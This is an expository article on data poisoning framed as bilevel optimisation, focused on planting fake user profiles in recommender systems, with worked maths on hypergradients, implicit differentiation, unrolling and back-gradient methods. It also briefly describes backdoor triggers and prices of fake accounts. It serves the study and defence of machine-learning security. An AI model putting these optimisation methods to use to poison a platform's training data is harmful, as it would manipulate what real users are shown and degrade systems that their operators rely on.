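# Data poisoning as bilevel optimisation, and its use against recommender systems

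## Recommender systems, matrix factorisation and planted ratings

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters a machine-learning model's training examples, and the owner then trains the model as usual. The aim may be to make the model's predictions worse overall or to change one particular prediction. Recommender systems, which pick the films, products or posts that a website shows to each visitor, are an obvious target because most of their training data come from the public.

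Research on poisoning attacks against recommender systems began around 2002 with false profiles that followed simple rules. From 2016, researchers also treated the choice of false data as a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem that contains a second one, the training of the model. Both kinds of attack depend on how a recommender turns a table of ratings into a list of suggestions.

### An incomplete table

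The ratings in a recommender system form a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Each cell holds the user's rating of the item, and nearly all the cells are empty. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) used film ratings from the MovieLens website, with 7,463 users, 3,404 films and about 4 per cent of the cells full. Collaborative filtering predicts the empty cells from the full ones, without using any description of the items, and recommends to each user the items with the highest predicted ratings.

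Star ratings are explicit feedback, because the user states an opinion. Clicks, purchases and viewing time are implicit feedback, which *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) describes as much more common in real systems. Implicit feedback is also harder to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky) points out that a person who never watched a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it, and that a television may be on while the viewer is asleep.

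The oldest way to fill in the table's missing ratings is to use the ratings of similar users. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of Joe, who likes three films. The system finds other users who liked the same three. All of them also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends it to Joe first. This is a user-to-user neighbourhood method. An item-to-item method compares columns (films) instead of rows (users), and predicts Joe's rating of a film from his own ratings of films that tend to be rated similarly.

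Joe sees only a short list of the top N items, not the predictions behind it. Lam and Riedl found that half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films, so an attacker who lifts a film from 900th place to 500th gains little. Most later work measures success by the hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose list of N items contains the target item. If the target appears in the ten-item lists of 30 users out of 1,000, the hit ratio HR@10 is 3 per cent.

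### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation gives each user u a short vector pᵤ and each item i a vector qᵢ of the same length, instead of comparing whole rows of ratings. The predicted rating is the inner product of the two vectors, qᵢ·pᵤ. For example, if a user has the vector (1.5, 0.5) and a film has (2.0, 1.0), the prediction is 1.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 3.5 stars. Real models use roughly 20 to 100 numbers per vector. Some of these numbers correspond to a recognisable quality, such as how serious a film is, and others have no evident meaning.

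Training looks for the vectors that best reproduce the known ratings rᵤᵢ. In the form that Koren and colleagues give, it minimises

Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − qᵢ·pᵤ)² + λ(‖qᵢ‖² + ‖pᵤ‖²) ],

where the sum runs over the known ratings only. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises long vectors, so that the model does not fit the few known ratings too closely and fail on the rest; the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Practical versions also add an average and two corrections. If the mean rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the mean and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, the starting estimate is 3.9, and the inner product has to account only for what remains.

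The same arithmetic explains how a stranger's ratings reach a genuine user. The user's vector describes that user alone, but training fits the film's vector to everybody's ratings of the film. Suppose that a batch of false top marks drags the film's vector from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.4, 1.8). The prediction for our user becomes 1.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 4.5 stars, although the user has rated nothing new. (In a full retraining the user's own vector would shift a little as well, because the vectors of other films move too.)

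Two procedures are commonly used for this minimisation. Stochastic gradient descent goes through the known ratings one at a time. For each, it computes the error e = rᵤᵢ − qᵢ·pᵤ and moves both vectors a small step γ in the direction that reduces it, so qᵢ becomes qᵢ + γ(e pᵤ − λqᵢ) and pᵤ becomes pᵤ + γ(e qᵢ − λpᵤ). Alternating minimisation fixes the item vectors and solves for the user vectors, then fixes the user vectors and solves for the item vectors, repeating until the vectors change little. Each half-step is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. However, the joint problem is not convex, so neither procedure is guaranteed in general to find the best vectors.

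Nuclear norm minimisation is a convex alternative to alternating minimisation, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two as the standard approaches. A table built from vectors of length k has rank at most k, meaning that all its rows are combinations of k basic rows. Nuclear norm minimisation searches over completed tables X directly, without fixing k in advance, and penalises the nuclear norm of X, the sum of its singular values. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so penalising their sum drives many of them to zero and leaves a table of low rank. Because the problem is convex, standard methods reach its global optimum.

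Clicks need a different loss because they provide only positive signals. A model fitted only to the filled cells would learn that everybody likes everything, so Hu and colleagues include every cell. The target value is 1 if the user has interacted with the item and 0 otherwise, and each squared error has a weight of 1 + αr, where r is the amount of interaction. With α = 40, which they found to work well for television viewing, a programme watched twice has a weight of 81, one abandoned after 70 per cent has a weight of 29, and one never watched has a weight of 1. Later papers call this model weighted regularised matrix factorisation (WRMF), and the poisoning literature often uses it as a test case. The sum can have billions of terms, too many for the one-at-a-time method, but alternating minimisation remains practical because nearly all the weights equal 1.

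### Why strangers can write training data

*Identifying Attack Models for Secure Recommendation* (Burke, Mobasher and colleagues, 2005) observes that a recommender is designed to let unknown users change its output, which would count as a security breach in most computer systems. In the paper's example, Alice is a reader and Eve an author on a site that scores books from 0 to 1. At first, the user most similar to Alice is a genuine one who gave Eve's book 0, so the system predicts that Alice would dislike it. Eve then opens five accounts whose ratings imitate those of real readers, except that all five give her book 1. One of them matches Alice's ratings exactly, so the prediction for Alice changes from 0 to 1. Using the three most similar users instead of one does not help, because two of the three are now Eve's accounts.

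Sellers have the most obvious motive for planting ratings. Lam and Riedl recall that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotations from invented critics. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) add in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* that rival platforms may want to make a competitor's recommendations completely useless.

Fake accounts cost little. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, vendors charged an average of $0.12 to get a fake Amazon account through the text-message check for new users, and $0.10 for X or Instagram. Prices varied far more by country, from an average of $0.10 in the UK to $4.93 in Japan. Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 per cent of the time with one large provider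 and over 90 per cent with another. An account that passes registration must also survive any later checks by the platform. Amazon blocked more than 275 million suspected fake reviews in 2024 and, by its own count, "hundreds of millions" in 2025. Attempts are therefore numerous, but these figures exclude any fake reviews that got through. They also cover only reviews, which are just one of the signals a recommender may train on.

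Poisoning alters the data a model trains on, whereas the attack that dominates research on image recognition leaves the trained model unchanged and alters a few pixels of the picture it has to classify. For a recommender, the equivalent input is a genuine user's history. Tang and colleagues note that an attacker could alter it only by breaking into that person's account, which is a matter for ordinary computer security. Fake users require no break-in because they only have to be in the data when the system next trains.

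### Profiles made by rule

In *Promoting Recommendations*, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2002) argued that researchers who compared recommenders on accuracy had left out robustness against malicious users. They also described and tested several attack strategies. In the hand-made attacks of the following years, every fake user gives the target item the highest rating (to "push" it) or the lowest (to "nuke" it), and fills the rest of the profile by a fixed rule that makes the account resemble a real user's.

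Lam and Riedl tested two attacks. In the random attack, the fake user's other ratings come from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the whole data set, which are 3.6 and 1.1 stars on MovieLens. In the average attack, each rating is distributed around the mean for that film. This requires more knowledge, though many sites publish these means. Burke and colleagues described a popular-item or "bandwagon" attack that requires less knowledge. The fake user rates a few best-sellers, which most genuine users have also rated, so their profiles overlap.

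Lam and Riedl used 100 average-attack profiles against a user-to-user system and raised the number of the 22 target films in a typical user's top 40 from 0.57 to about eleven. Against an item-to-item system, the same profiles left that number below one. The mean prediction error rose by no more than 0.023 stars in any of their experiments, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed the attacks.

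That result is less alarming given the size of the attack. The 100 fake users made up a little over 1 per cent of all accounts, but each rated every film on the site, and together they supplied about a quarter of the ratings in the poisoned data. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide them, and counting the ratings per account would have exposed them. Still, crude attacks need little information. O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, found that attacks could succeed even when the attacker knew little about the domain.

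The deeper limitation is that a recipe does not optimise for a goal. It does not use the loss that the recommender minimises or measure how far the target has climbed, so more computing power cannot improve it. An average-attack profile, for example, stays close to the item means so that it resembles many users at once. This is a sensible guess about a user-to-user method but, on Lam and Riedl's evidence, a poor one about an item-to-item method. Li and colleagues conclude that a system that withstands these attacks may still be vulnerable to an attacker who fits the false ratings to the algorithm. Tang and colleagues add that profiles from one recipe correlate strongly with one another, which makes them easy to detect, and that a recipe written for one purpose is hard to adapt to another.

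### What the attacker knows and may do

An attacker needs some knowledge of a recommender system to fit false ratings to its algorithm. Published attacks differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows about the training data, the type of model and the model's parameters. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, grey-box when the attacker knows the algorithm but not the parameters, and black-box when the attacker knows neither.

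Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has complete knowledge, citing Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The assumption is useful for testing a system against the strongest opponent, but it probably overstates what most outsiders know. Tang and colleagues consider knowledge of the data more realistic than knowledge of the model, since anyone could collect product ratings from Amazon and follower data from Twitter. An attacker who has the data but can't see the platform's model (the victim model) can train a surrogate model, design the fake users against it, and hope that they have the same effect on the victim model.

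The attacker also has a limited budget, which Li and colleagues describe with three numbers, α, B and Λ. The attacker may add up to αm fake users, where m is the number of genuine users. Each fake user may rate at most B items, and each rating must lie between −Λ and Λ on a scale centred on zero. The attacker may pursue an availability attack, which makes the predictions worse in general, or an integrity attack, which raises or lowers the predicted ratings of particular items.

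In these terms, Lam and Riedl's largest attack had α of about 1.3 per cent and B equal to the whole catalogue of 3,404 films. The average genuine user in their data had rated 134. If B were limited to 134, the same 100 accounts would contribute 1.3 per cent of the ratings instead of a quarter, and it would matter a good deal which films each account rated and what ratings it gave.

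## Poisoning as a problem with two levels

Within a given budget, the best fake profiles are the ones that leave the recommender most useful to the attacker once it has trained on them. Comparing two sets of profiles therefore means working out what the recommender would learn from each. In general form, the attacker looks for planted data D_p that

maximise A(θ*) over all D_p in F,

where θ* minimises L(D ∪ D_p, θ) over θ.

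The second line is the inner problem, the owner's ordinary training. D is the clean data, θ the model's parameters, and L the training loss on clean and planted data together. The owner solves this problem without knowing that some of the data are planted. The set F contains every choice the attack budget allows, such as every group of fake users within Li and colleagues' three limits. The outer objective, A, measures what the attacker wants from the trained model.

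For matrix factorisation, θ is all the user and item vectors, L is the penalised squared error, and A might be the average predicted rating of one film among genuine users. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats the bilevel problem as the fundamental form of data poisoning and other methods as heuristics for it. On that view, an average-attack profile is a guess at the solution to the bilevel problem.

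### One planted rating

The smallest example has one parameter. Suppose that θ is a model's estimate of a film's rating on a scale from −2 to 2. Nine genuine ratings average 0, and the attacker adds a tenth, p. The model minimises the sum of the ten squared errors (r − θ)² plus a penalty λθ². Setting the derivative to zero gives p − 10θ − λθ = 0, so

θ* = p / (10 + λ).

An attacker who wants the highest possible estimate has the objective A(θ) = θ and should plant p = 2, the largest rating allowed. With no penalty (λ = 0), the estimate rises from 0 to 0.2. With λ = 10, it rises only to 0.1.

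If the calculation ignores retraining, the derivative of the outer objective with respect to p is zero. The objective A(θ) = θ does not contain p, so moving p from −2 to 2 changes nothing if θ stays at 0. When retraining is included, the derivative is called the hypergradient and equals 1/(10 + λ), or 0.1 without a penalty. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe the same obstacle for much larger models. Planted data affect the outer objective only through the trained parameters, so simply alternating gradient steps between the attacker and the model gives a zero gradient for the planted data.

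### What the attacker changes, and why

The example adds a data point without changing the existing ones. Lu and colleagues consider this more realistic than altering existing data, which would usually require breaking into the owner's database. Fake users also add data in this way, because they only add rows to the ratings table.

In a classification problem, each training example consists of features, such as the pixels of an image, and a label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they change the labels, the features or both. An attacker who changes only labels has to choose which ones to change. According to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), random changes can fall far short of the best choice, and finding the best choice is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Responses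 that vary continuously are easier to handle. In a test case from *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker shifts the numerical responses of real data points, within a limit on the total shift.

Attacks that change only the features can go unnoticed when a person checks the labels. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses a related set-up in which the attacker adds a fixed number of examples, with labels chosen in advance, and optimises only their features. An attacker who creates a fake user in a recommender controls both the features and the labels, by choosing which items to rate and what ratings to give them.

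The outer objective can vary too. For an availability attack, A is usually the model's loss on clean data. The attacker cannot see the model's future inputs, so they often use a separate validation set instead. This loss excludes the planted points because they will not be among those inputs. In the one-number example, retraining raises the total squared error on the nine genuine ratings by 9θ*², which is 0.36 when p = 2 and λ = 0. Planting −2 raises the error by the same amount, but it would be the worst choice for the attacker who wanted a high estimate.

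An integrity attack evaluates A only on the predictions the attacker wants to change. Cinà and colleagues give a mixed objective, in which the attacker minimises the sum of two losses: one on ordinary validation examples with their correct labels, and one on the target examples with the labels the attacker wants. The first loss keeps the model accurate on other inputs. A seller who wants to promote one product without making the site's other recommendations worse, which could draw attention to the attack, would want a similar objective.

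### Early attacks on classifiers and regression

Research on this problem began with classifiers and was later extended to recommenders. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) described an attack that has both levels, though they did not use the word "bilevel". A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on either side. Its hinge loss is zero for an example on the correct side and outside the margin, and grows steadily as the example moves into the margin and across the boundary. The attacker adds one training example with a fixed label and chooses its features to maximise the retrained machine's hinge loss on a validation set.

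The method starts with a copy of a genuine example and switches its label. It moves the copy a small step in the direction that most increases the validation loss, retrains the machine, and repeats until the loss barely rises. Biggio and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits, training the machine to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. Each task had 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they describe in detail, one planted image raised the error rate from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. The switched label caused only part of this increase, because the error kept rising as the image changed. A 7 labelled "1" gradually lost the slant of its lower stroke and looked more like a 1.

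Those figures come from selected runs with very small training sets, in which one image was about 1 per cent of the data. When Biggio and colleagues averaged over many random samples, the error still grew with the number of planted images, but it varied a good deal between samples. They also assumed that the attacker controlled the label and knew the training data, and called the second assumption generally unrealistic.

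Later results suggest that simple models are often, but not always, vulnerable. In 2026, Costa and colleagues found that optimised attacks reduced the predictive performance of logistic regression on most of the eight data sets they tested. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether availability attacks could seriously damage deep neural networks in practical settings.

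Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, stated the problem explicitly as bilevel optimisation. Their attacker does not try to do as much damage as possible. Instead, the attacker minimises

R(θ*) + E(D′, D),

where D′ is the altered version of the clean data D. The risk R measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, for example its distance from a target model. The effort E measures how much the attacker has changed the data. In the one-number example without a penalty, an attacker with a target of exactly 0.1 would plant a rating of 1, because 2 would overshoot.

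Data poisoning is closely related to machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows how a student learns designs the best lesson for a given goal. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) lists training-set poisoning among the field's applications. It also describes a version of the teaching problem that minimises the cost of the teaching data while requiring that the student learn well enough. An attacker with a fixed budget instead seeks the best result within that budget.

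Mei and Zhu's first experiment used 1,600 wines with 11 measured properties. The attacker wanted a support vector machine to treat alcohol as the only property related to quality, and could alter the measurements but not the quality labels. The optimised attack reached its target model with an effort of 370. A simpler method, which changed each wine's measurements just enough to fit the target model, took an effort of 515. In a second experiment, the attacker wanted a spam filter based on logistic regression to ignore the word "credit". The optimised attack took an effort of 232, compared with 390 for deleting the word's count from every email.

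Their third experiment shows that the best attack depends on how effort is defined. The data were the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to them falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wanted to hide this warming trend by making the line flat. When effort was the sum of the squared changes, the best attack altered nearly every year. When it was the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack altered only the last year. For a slope of exactly −0.1, the first attack changes no year by more than 5 days, while the second adds about 172 frozen days to a single year. Both flatten the line, but anyone looking at a plot would notice the second. An effort function is therefore a useful stand-in for secrecy only if it penalises the changes a defender would see.

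In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked the step that determines which features a model uses. They tested three linear methods for detecting malicious PDF files, training them on 300 files represented by counts of 114 keywords. One method, LASSO, sets many weights to exactly zero and so keeps only some of the keywords. Its error rate rose from 2 to 20 per cent when planted files made up 20 per cent of the training data. Ridge regression, which spreads its weights more evenly, and the elastic net, which combines LASSO and ridge, did slightly better.

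It took much less planted data to disrupt the choice of keywords. With less than 5 per cent of the data planted, LASSO's top-ranked keywords overlapped with its original choice hardly more than a random selection would have. Xiao and colleagues also found no substantial difference when the attacker used a separate sample of similar files instead of the real training data.

### When both sides share one loss

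An availability attack can be simplified by giving both levels the same loss. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) do this in two steps. The first replaces the loss on future data with the loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable if both come from the same distribution and the model does not overfit. The second adds the loss on the planted data. Losses are never negative, so the new total is at least as large as the loss on the clean data. The attacker's problem becomes

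maximise over D_p the minimum over θ of L(D ∪ D_p, θ).

This is a minimax problem, or a zero-sum game, since whatever one side gains the other loses. It is easier to solve because the planted data now appear directly in the attacker's objective. In the one-number example with λ = 0, the shared loss contains the term (p − θ)², whose derivative with respect to p is 2(p − θ) even if the model is not retrained. At the trained value of θ, this is also the derivative with retraining included, because a small change in θ has no first-order effect on a loss that θ already minimises.

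The drawback is that the shared loss includes the error on the planted rating, which harms no genuine user. With p = 2, the shared loss is 3.6 higher than the loss on the nine genuine ratings before the attack. The planted rating accounts for 3.24 of this, because it lies 1.8 from the new estimate, and the genuine ratings account for the other 0.36. The best choice here is still p = 2 or p = −2 in both versions of the problem, but in a larger problem the attacker could waste the budget on points that the model fits badly and that do not otherwise affect it. Lu and colleagues criticise the shared loss because it does not necessarily reflect the effect on test data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* likewise says that the upper bound is fairly tight only if the model ends up fitting the planted data well.

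The simplification does not extend to integrity attacks. If the attacker cares about one film, the average loss over all clean ratings is a poor measure of whether the attack has worked.

### Backdoors and the order of play

A backdoor attack also starts with planted training data, but the attacker has to act again after training. The attacker first teaches the model to associate a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, with a chosen answer. Later, the attacker adds the trigger to an input and gets that answer, while inputs without the trigger produce normal results. Cinà and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem too, with the outer objective measured partly on validation examples that contain the trigger. Most fake-user attacks lack this second step, because an attacker who can only open new accounts cannot add a trigger to a genuine user's history.

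All these problems can be described as what economists call Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will then make its own best response. In data poisoning, the attacker usually leads by planting data, and the owner follows by training on them. Lu and colleagues also considered the reverse order, in which the defender acts first, and found that the order made a significant difference to the results. In the one-number example, an owner who expected an attack could choose λ = 10 beforehand and halve its effect, but genuine opinions would also move the estimate only half as far.

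Some adversarial problems have two levels but no poisoned training data. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) deals with spammers and writers of fake reviews who change their text to get past a classifier that is already in use. The aim is to train a classifier that will still work after they adapt.

### When training has more than one solution

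The general formulation assumes that training has a single best solution, θ*. Costa and colleagues prove that this holds for logistic regression with a squared penalty on its coefficients, whatever data the attacker plants. Other models can fit the same data equally well in several ways, and the attacker's result then depends on which solution training finds.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts a rating of θ² for one film and θ for another. Its only training example is the attacker's rating of the first film, p, which must lie between 0 and 1. Training minimises (p − θ²)², and both θ = √p and θ = −√p reduce this to zero. The attacker wants a high prediction for the second film. If the attacker sets p = 1, that prediction will be either 1 or −1.

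The optimistic version of a bilevel problem assumes that ties break in the attacker's favour. The attacker's best choice is then p = 1, which gives a prediction of 1. The pessimistic version assumes that ties break against the attacker, so a rating of p produces a prediction of −√p. The best choice is then p = 0, which guarantees a prediction of 0. The best ratings in the two versions are at opposite ends of the permitted range, although the model, the budget and the attacker's goal are the same.

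A tie between models that fit the training data equally well matters only if they give different predictions for the target. In matrix factorisation, for example, rotating all the user and item vectors together changes the solution but leaves every inner product, and therefore every prediction, the same.

*On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) illustrates such a disagreement with a classifier trained on only two artificial points, one from each class. Many boundaries classify both points correctly. The best also classifies the whole original data set correctly, while the worst misclassifies it. The outer problem in this example is to make the classifier accurate, so the optimistic solution is the accurate one. For an attacker who wants errors, the optimistic solution would be the inaccurate one.

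Mei and Zhu's formulation is optimistic because it minimises the attacker's objective jointly over the data and the trained model, which lets the attacker pick among equally good models. This is the more cautious assumption for someone assessing a system's exposure, because the optimistic value cannot understate what a given set of planted data will achieve if the owner trains to an exact minimum. The optimistic version is also usually easier to compute.

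Real training does not break ties in favour of either side. In the example with θ², gradient descent with small steps reaches 1 if it starts from θ = 0.5 and −1 if it starts from θ = −0.5. Vicol and colleagues point out that most widely used bilevel algorithms are designed to find neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic solution. Some restart training from the same initial parameters after every change to the data, while others continue from the current parameters to save time. When there are ties, the two procedures can produce different models and therefore different planted data.

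## Differentiating through training

An attacker could improve planted data by trial and error, raising one rating slightly, retraining the recommender, and checking whether the outer objective has gone up. Each rating needs its own retraining, so with a hundred fake users and 134 ratings each, finding the direction for one small step takes 13,400 retrainings. The hypergradient gives all 13,400 derivatives from a single trained model and some algebra. The attacker moves every rating a little in the direction given by these derivatives, resets any value that breaks the attack budget to the nearest permitted one, retrains, and repeats.

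By the chain rule, the derivative of the outer objective A with respect to the planted data p is

dA/dp = ∂A/∂p + (dθ*/dp)ᵀ ∂A/∂θ.

The term ∂A/∂p is usually zero, because most outer objectives do not contain the planted data. The term ∂A/∂θ is an ordinary gradient, which standard software computes efficiently. The difficult term is dθ*/dp, the response of the trained parameters to a change in the data.

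### Using the optimality condition

When training has reached a minimum, the slope of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero:

∂L/∂θ (p, θ*(p)) = 0.

This holds whatever the attacker plants, so the left-hand side stays at zero as p changes. Differentiating it with respect to p, and allowing for the movement of θ*, gives

M + H (dθ*/dp) = 0, and therefore dθ*/dp = −H⁻¹M.

In this use of implicit differentiation, H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, and M is the mixed second derivative ∂²L/∂θ∂p. M measures how much a change in the planted data changes the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, and H measures how sharply the loss curves. The same change in slope moves the minimum further when the loss curves less sharply.

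In the one-number example, nine genuine ratings average 0 and the attacker plants a tenth, p. With λ = 0, the slope of the loss is 20θ − 2p, so H = 20 and M = −2. The formula gives −(1/20)(−2) = 1/10, which matches the exact solution θ* = p/10. With λ = 10, H doubles to 40 and the response halves to 0.05.

The formula assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable, the Hessian is invertible, and θ* is an exact minimiser. The slope is zero at maxima and saddle points as well as at minima, but if the loss is convex, every point with zero slope is a global minimum. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) states that all earlier gradient-based poisoning attacks targeted models with convex losses.

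### Following the training steps

Unrolling differentiates the training procedure instead of its end point. Gradient descent with step size η updates the parameters by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∂L/∂θ (p, θₜ).

Let Sₜ be the derivative of θₜ with respect to p. Differentiating both sides of the update gives

Sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) Sₜ − ηMₜ,

where I is the identity matrix, and Hₜ and Mₜ are the second derivatives at θₜ. The recursion begins at S₀ = 0, because the starting parameters do not depend on the planted data.

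In the one-number example with η = 0.025, the multiplier is 1 − 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 and the added term is −0.025 × (−2) = 0.05, so each derivative is half the previous one plus 0.05. The first three are 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, and the sequence tends to 0.1, so stopping after three steps misses an eighth of the full response.

That does no harm in this example, because the sign is right and the attacker still moves p up to 2. But in a model with several parameters, truncation can change the direction of the gradient as well as its size. Suppose the model has a second, independent parameter, again with M = −2 but with a curvature of only 0.2. The true responses of the two parameters are 0.1 and 10. After three steps, unrolling gives 0.0875 and about 0.15, so the two look almost equally responsive, although the second is actually 100 times as responsive as the first. The estimate for the second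 parameter needs about 920 steps to come within 1 per cent of its final value.

If the owner also stops after three steps from the same starting point, the truncated answer of 0.0875 is exactly how the owner's estimate responds, and the implicit answer of 0.1 is too high. Implicit differentiation describes a model trained to a minimum, while unrolling describes a particular training run. The distinction matters for neural networks because, as Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026) point out in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, training them to an exact minimum takes too much computation, so in practice people apply the implicit formula at whatever parameters they have reached.

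Unrolling also needs a lot of memory. Sₜ has a row for every parameter and a column for every planted number, so programs usually avoid building it by working backwards from the last step, as backpropagation does. This requires the parameters from every step. BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, takes up about 440 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so storing 1,000 steps would take about 440 gigabytes.

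### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

Implicit differentiation needs no record of training, but it involves inverting the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Two changes make the calculation practical.

One option is to multiply in a different order. The attacker solves a single linear system, Hv = ∂A/∂θ, instead of computing how every parameter responds to every planted number. This takes one solve however many ratings the attacker has planted. The hypergradient is then −Mᵀv (plus ∂A/∂p if that is not zero). In the one-number example, A(θ) = θ, so 20v = 1 and v = 0.05, and the hypergradient is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1.

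The other change is never to write the Hessian down. The methods that solve the system need only the product of H with some vector z, and the difference between two gradients gives it approximately:

Hz ≈ [∇L(θ + hz) − ∇L(θ)] / h, for a small number h.

In the example, moving θ by 0.01 changes the slope by 0.2, so the curvature is 0.2/0.01 = 20. Conjugate gradients, a standard method for linear systems, computes v using one of these Hessian-vector products per iteration. It converges quickly if the loss curves by similar amounts in all directions, and slowly if some directions are much flatter than others.

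A truncated Neumann series is simpler. It uses the identity

H⁻¹ = η [ I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + … ],

which holds if η is small enough and H has only positive curvatures. With η = 0.025, the sums of one, two and three terms lead to hypergradients of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.0875, the same numbers as unrolling. This is no coincidence. Liao and colleagues show that unrolling from a model already at its minimum adds up the Neumann series term by term, so the two derivations agree in the limit. Some large-scale methods keep only the first term, which amounts to replacing H with the identity matrix. For the two-parameter model above, that shortcut gives both parameters the same response.

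The influence function, a tool from robust statistics, uses the same inverse Hessian. It estimates how the trained parameters would change if one training example z received slightly more weight:

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*),

where ε is the extra weight and ℓ the loss on that example. An attacker can use it to compare many candidate points without retraining. In the model trained on the nine genuine ratings alone, H = 18, and the influence of a new rating p is p/9. For p = 2 it predicts that the estimate will rise to 0.22, while retraining gives 0.2. The prediction is worse for groups. Nine planted ratings of 2 would raise the estimate to 1, but adding up their influences gives 2, because the calculation ignores the extra curvature that the planted ratings bring. An attack that follows the hypergradient avoids this error by retraining after every step, but it also has to solve a new linear system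 each time.

### Running training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted to attack neural networks, but they considered that exact training would take too much computation and a full record of the steps too much memory. They used back-gradient optimisation, a method from research on tuning a model's settings. It unrolls a limited number of training steps, then works backwards through them, recomputing the earlier parameters instead of storing them.

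The calculation starts from the final parameters, with w = ∂A/∂θ and a running total of zero. For each training step, in reverse order, it subtracts ηMᵀw from the total, replaces w with (I − ηH)w, and undoes the step to recover the previous parameters. In the one-number example, w takes the values 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125 to the total, giving 0.0875 as before. The running time grows in proportion to the number of steps, but memory use does not grow.

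The algorithm of Muñoz-González and colleagues reverses gradient descent only approximately, although they describe the reversal as exact for a fixed step size. It undoes a step by adding back the gradient at the later parameters, while the original step used the gradient at the earlier ones. With p = 2 and a start at 0, three steps take the estimate to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175. Going back from 0.175 by their rule leads to 0.1625 instead of 0.15. This doesn't change the hypergradient here, because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a neural network they vary, so the error can affect the hypergradient, though it shrinks as the steps get smaller. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running average of past updates, which makes exact reversal possible apart from rounding errors.

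In their 2017 experiments, unrolling a short training run was enough to produce damaging data. One test attacked spam filters trained on 100 emails, with about 15 per cent of the training data planted. The error rate of logistic regression rose to as much as 30 per cent after an attack that unrolled 100 steps, and that of a network with ten hidden neurons rose to as much as 25 per cent after one that unrolled 200. In a test on handwritten digits with 1,000 training images, an attack that unrolled 60 steps almost doubled the error rate of logistic regression, with planted images making up less than 6 per cent of the data. Randomly changed labels did much less damage. These training sets were tiny by modern standards, so the results are better evidence of the quality of the gradients than of the danger to a deployed system.

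### How much training each step needs

Every change to the planted data requires retraining the model. Continuing from the current parameters, known as a warm start, saves time when the data have changed only a little. Single-loop methods take just one training step between changes.

Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo (2023), in *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction*, worked out how errors in training carry over to the hypergradient. They assume that each training step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most q, where q is less than 1. Their bound on the hypergradient's error has three terms, proportional to the error in the trained parameters, the error in the solution of the linear system, and the product of the two. The constant in the first term can grow like 1/(1 − q)², which is 4 in the one-number example, where q = 0.5, but 40,000 when q = 0.995, the rate for the flatter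 parameter in the two-parameter model. The actual error may be far smaller than the bound. In the one-number example, unfinished training causes no error in the implicit formula, since H and M do not depend on θ. Still, where training converges slowly, an attacker has reason to distrust a hypergradient from a half-trained model.

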